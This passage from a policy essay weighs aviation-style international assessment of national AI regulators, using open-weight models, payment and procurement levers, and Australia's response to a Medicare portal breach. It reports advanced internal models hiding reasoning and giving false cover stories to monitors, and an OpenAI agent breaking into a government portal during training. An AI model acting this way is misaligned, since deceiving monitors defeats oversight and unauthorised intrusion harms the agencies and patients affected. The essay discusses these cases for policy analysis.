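Such a list would be weaker than ICAO's standards, though, because it would describe procedures without defining a safe model. An aircraft inspector can look up how long a crack may grow before the airline has to replace the part. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. A country could therefore carry out every procedure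 on the list and still have dangerous models.

### What foreign assessors could see

Foreign assessors could compare the AI regulator's files with those of one or two companies, as the FAA does on an IASA visit. They would not need a developer's code or the model itself, so most trade secrets would be protected. The comparison would also expose a regulator that had never refused or corrected anything.

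The files are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or produce a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An aircraft engine runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model that deceives its monitors could lead an inspector to record, in good faith, a pass it did not deserve.

In aviation, ramp inspections provide a second check on the home country's oversight. Outsiders can also test an AI model after its release, but they depend on the home country to oversee everything that happens before then.

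### Keeping a model out

Developers offer AI models in two main forms. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

| | Aircraft | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where officials can stop it | At the border or the airport | Through the developer, app stores and internet providers | At companies that host copies, but hardly at all on private computers |
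| How people get round a ban | With great difficulty | Through a foreign connection or a reseller | By downloading a copy from another site |
| What happens after a later downgrade | Officials can refuse the next flight | The developer can switch off access | Existing copies keep working |

Governments can exclude a hosted model fairly effectively, as Italy did with ChatGPT. China's regulator can have foreign AI services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Some people will get around a block, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to.

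Open-weight models are a much bigger problem because they are nearly as good as the best hosted models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the two using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete and found that it was about 4.4 months.

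Residents of a market that banned American hosted models in December could therefore still download a model about as capable as the best public American model of early September. The gap could be larger for a specific danger, such as skill at hacking, which an index of general ability may measure poorly. But a ban on hosted models would mainly delay access, and three months is long enough to repair some vulnerable software but not to build a new regulator.

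Banning the weights themselves would be hard to enforce and politically unattractive. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Cloud hosts, payments, procurement and chips

Large open models are less free of control than they look, because few people can run one at home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80:

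1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

Most businesses therefore rent the model from a cloud company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. If a government told hosts to drop models from countries that had failed the assessment, the order would affect much of the commercial use of those models. It would not affect smaller models that run on a laptop, or hosts abroad with no local business.

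Blocking payments is a useful way to restrict access to hosted models. A 2006 US law requires banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites, and a government could treat subscriptions to an uncertified model in the same way. This would not stop people from downloading model weights that are free.

Public procurement is the easiest form of market access to restrict, because a government can decline to buy. Australia barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025 without having to block anything on the public internet. A developer loses only its public contracts, but these may include large ones with hospitals, schools and tax offices.

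Chip controls work earlier, but only the few supplier countries can use them. They are no help to a large consumer market without a chip industry, and no country could easily use them against the United States.

### Who would feel the loss

American developers have a lot to lose abroad. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. In Nepal, the hotels and airlines that suffered from the EU ban could not get the law changed. American AI companies have more influence over their government, and the head of at least one has already asked Congress for mandatory testing. If they lost foreign customers because of poor oversight, they might press harder for a competent federal regulator.

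They might find it quicker, though, to ask the White House to threaten tariffs, as it did over European digital rules. The American government also regards AI as a source of national power, so it would be less willing than Thailand or Kyrgyzstan to let foreign officials decide whether its oversight was good enough.

Chinese developers would be hard to pressure for a different reason. A company that gives away its model weights earns little from most foreign users, so it would lose little if a foreign government told those users to stop using its models. A country with no AI industry has no AI sales to lose, although it may later attract companies avoiding stricter rules.

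### The way back

A country that failed the assessment would at least know what to fix, because the eight questions would produce a list of findings like the one Thailand worked through to regain Category 1. Many early findings in AI would be simple to describe, such as having no power to enter a developer's premises or no deadline for reporting incidents.

Correcting them could take years. Congress would have to pass a law, and the new regulator would have to hire people whom the companies also want. Meanwhile the models would keep changing. Going by Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out 84 days apart. Mexico's second downgrade lasted nearly 28 months, or about 850 days:

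850 ÷ 84 ≈ 10 releases

A similar wait in AI would shut a developer out for about ten generations of its main product. That makes the penalty powerful, but it also gives the developer's government a strong reason to contest the verdict instead of addressing the findings. The standard would also keep changing, so a country could correct every original finding and then fail on a new requirement.

### Models that nobody sells

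Conditional market access is based on the assumption that the danger begins when a product enters the market. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Unreleased models have already caused serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

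Customs officers and app stores cannot keep out a model that is not for sale. If a developer used its best model only to do research and write software, it could even sell the results abroad without exporting the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training.

This is also the best argument for judging a country's oversight instead of testing products. An assessor could check whether the home regulator inspects internal models, and the importing country could restrict the developer's commercial products until the regulator did so. The threat would weaken as internal use became more valuable. A developer that expected to earn more from its own AI research than from Australian subscriptions would have little reason to accept inspection.

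### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation.

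OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. It later named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

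Under an aviation-style agreement, Australia could have asked for consultations with the American regulator and presented findings. It might have demanded a rule that limits which websites an agent can reach during training, and evidence that inspectors check whether developers follow it. It could also have asked for proof that somebody in the American government had made OpenAI fix the problem, and for a duty to warn a foreign government within, for example, three days of discovering a breach. Going by the August date, that duty would have brought the warning forward by at least:

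29 − 3 = 26 days

It would not have prevented the breach, and OpenAI would still have taken up to eight weeks to discover it.

Australia would have struggled to find anyone to negotiate with, since there was no US federal AI regulator to sign a record of the findings. OpenAI may also have had no duty under California's law to report the break-in at the statistics portal, even to its home state. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the break-in probably falls outside them.

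Australia would also have failed its own test. In April 2026, the government still planned to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, according to its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). It changed course in November and now plans a regulator that could penalise developers for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provided for people qualified to do this work, a question foreign assessors would also ask under the fourth element.

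### What a freeze or a ban would have cost

The two measures could only have worked as pressure. They would not have stopped the agent, which reached the portal over the internet and did not need access to the Australian market.

Australia accounts for about 1.6 per cent of the world economy. If a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion earned it in proportion to the size of each economy, its Australian sales would be:

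65 × 0.016 ≈ $1 billion a year

A ban would cost the developer all of that. A freeze like the FAA's would let existing customers keep their current models but block new models and new customers. If Australian sales would otherwise have doubled within a year, a freeze would leave the developer's annual sales $1 billion below expectations by the end of that year, so it could soon hurt as much as a ban. This takes much longer in aviation, where traffic grows by a few per cent a year.

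However, people could get around a freeze by downloading new models. Suppose Australia had imposed a freeze on 19 September, when the prime minister's office learned of the breach. Claude Fable 5.1 would have been one of the best models Australians could keep using. By 4 November, less than seven weeks later, they could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka scores about equal to Claude Fable 5.1. The freeze would also need an exception for security updates, or it would make the remaining models more dangerous.

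The costs to Australia are harder to estimate. OpenAI claims that the country could gain A$115 billion a year by 2030, according to Cyber Daily, but the company profits if Australians believe this. If a ban cost only a twentieth of that, because most people found substitutes, the loss would be:

115 ÷ 20 = A$5.75 billion a year

The figure of one twentieth is a guess, but it shows how a ban could hurt Australia more than it would hurt any single developer. A poor rating of American oversight would also hurt Anthropic and Google, which had nothing to do with the breach, and some of their customers would switch to Chinese models that Australia bans from its government's devices.

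Australia has a few easier ways to apply pressure. Its land and renewable energy make it a sought-after location for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The prime minister's department (PM&C) reviewed the incident, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommended encouraging developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" with them. A developer with staff and buildings in Sydney is easier to fine, but a government that has worked hard to attract a data centre may not want to upset its owner.

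Publicity had some effect even without restrictions. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). By early October, OpenAI had apologised, set up an Australian taskforce and promised parliament that it would report incidents immediately. But these are one company's promises, which it could later drop, and they don't change American oversight.

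### A group of mid-sized markets

Australia could have more influence if it acted with Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea. Their approximate shares of the world economy in 2025 add up to:

1.6 + 3.7 + 3.4 + 1.9 + 1.6 ≈ 12 per cent

By the same rough method, that would put nearly $8 billion of the developer's annual revenue at risk, compared with $1 billion in Australia alone. The group's combined economy would be about two-thirds the size of the EU's. Its members could also share the cost of assessors, whom each country would otherwise have to recruit from the same small pool.

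This would probably change how developers behave. Few would refuse to report breaches within three days, or to let outsiders test their internal agents, if refusal meant losing government contracts in five rich countries. It seems much less likely to make Congress create a regulator. All five countries depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington could offer any of them better trade terms for leaving the group. They also compete with one another for data centres, so a developer could reward the first member to relax its rules.

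Each member could reduce that temptation by writing the same conditions into its procurement law, which a minister could not quietly waive for one investor. But these conditions would apply to companies, so an American developer could meet all of them even if its own government carried out no inspections.
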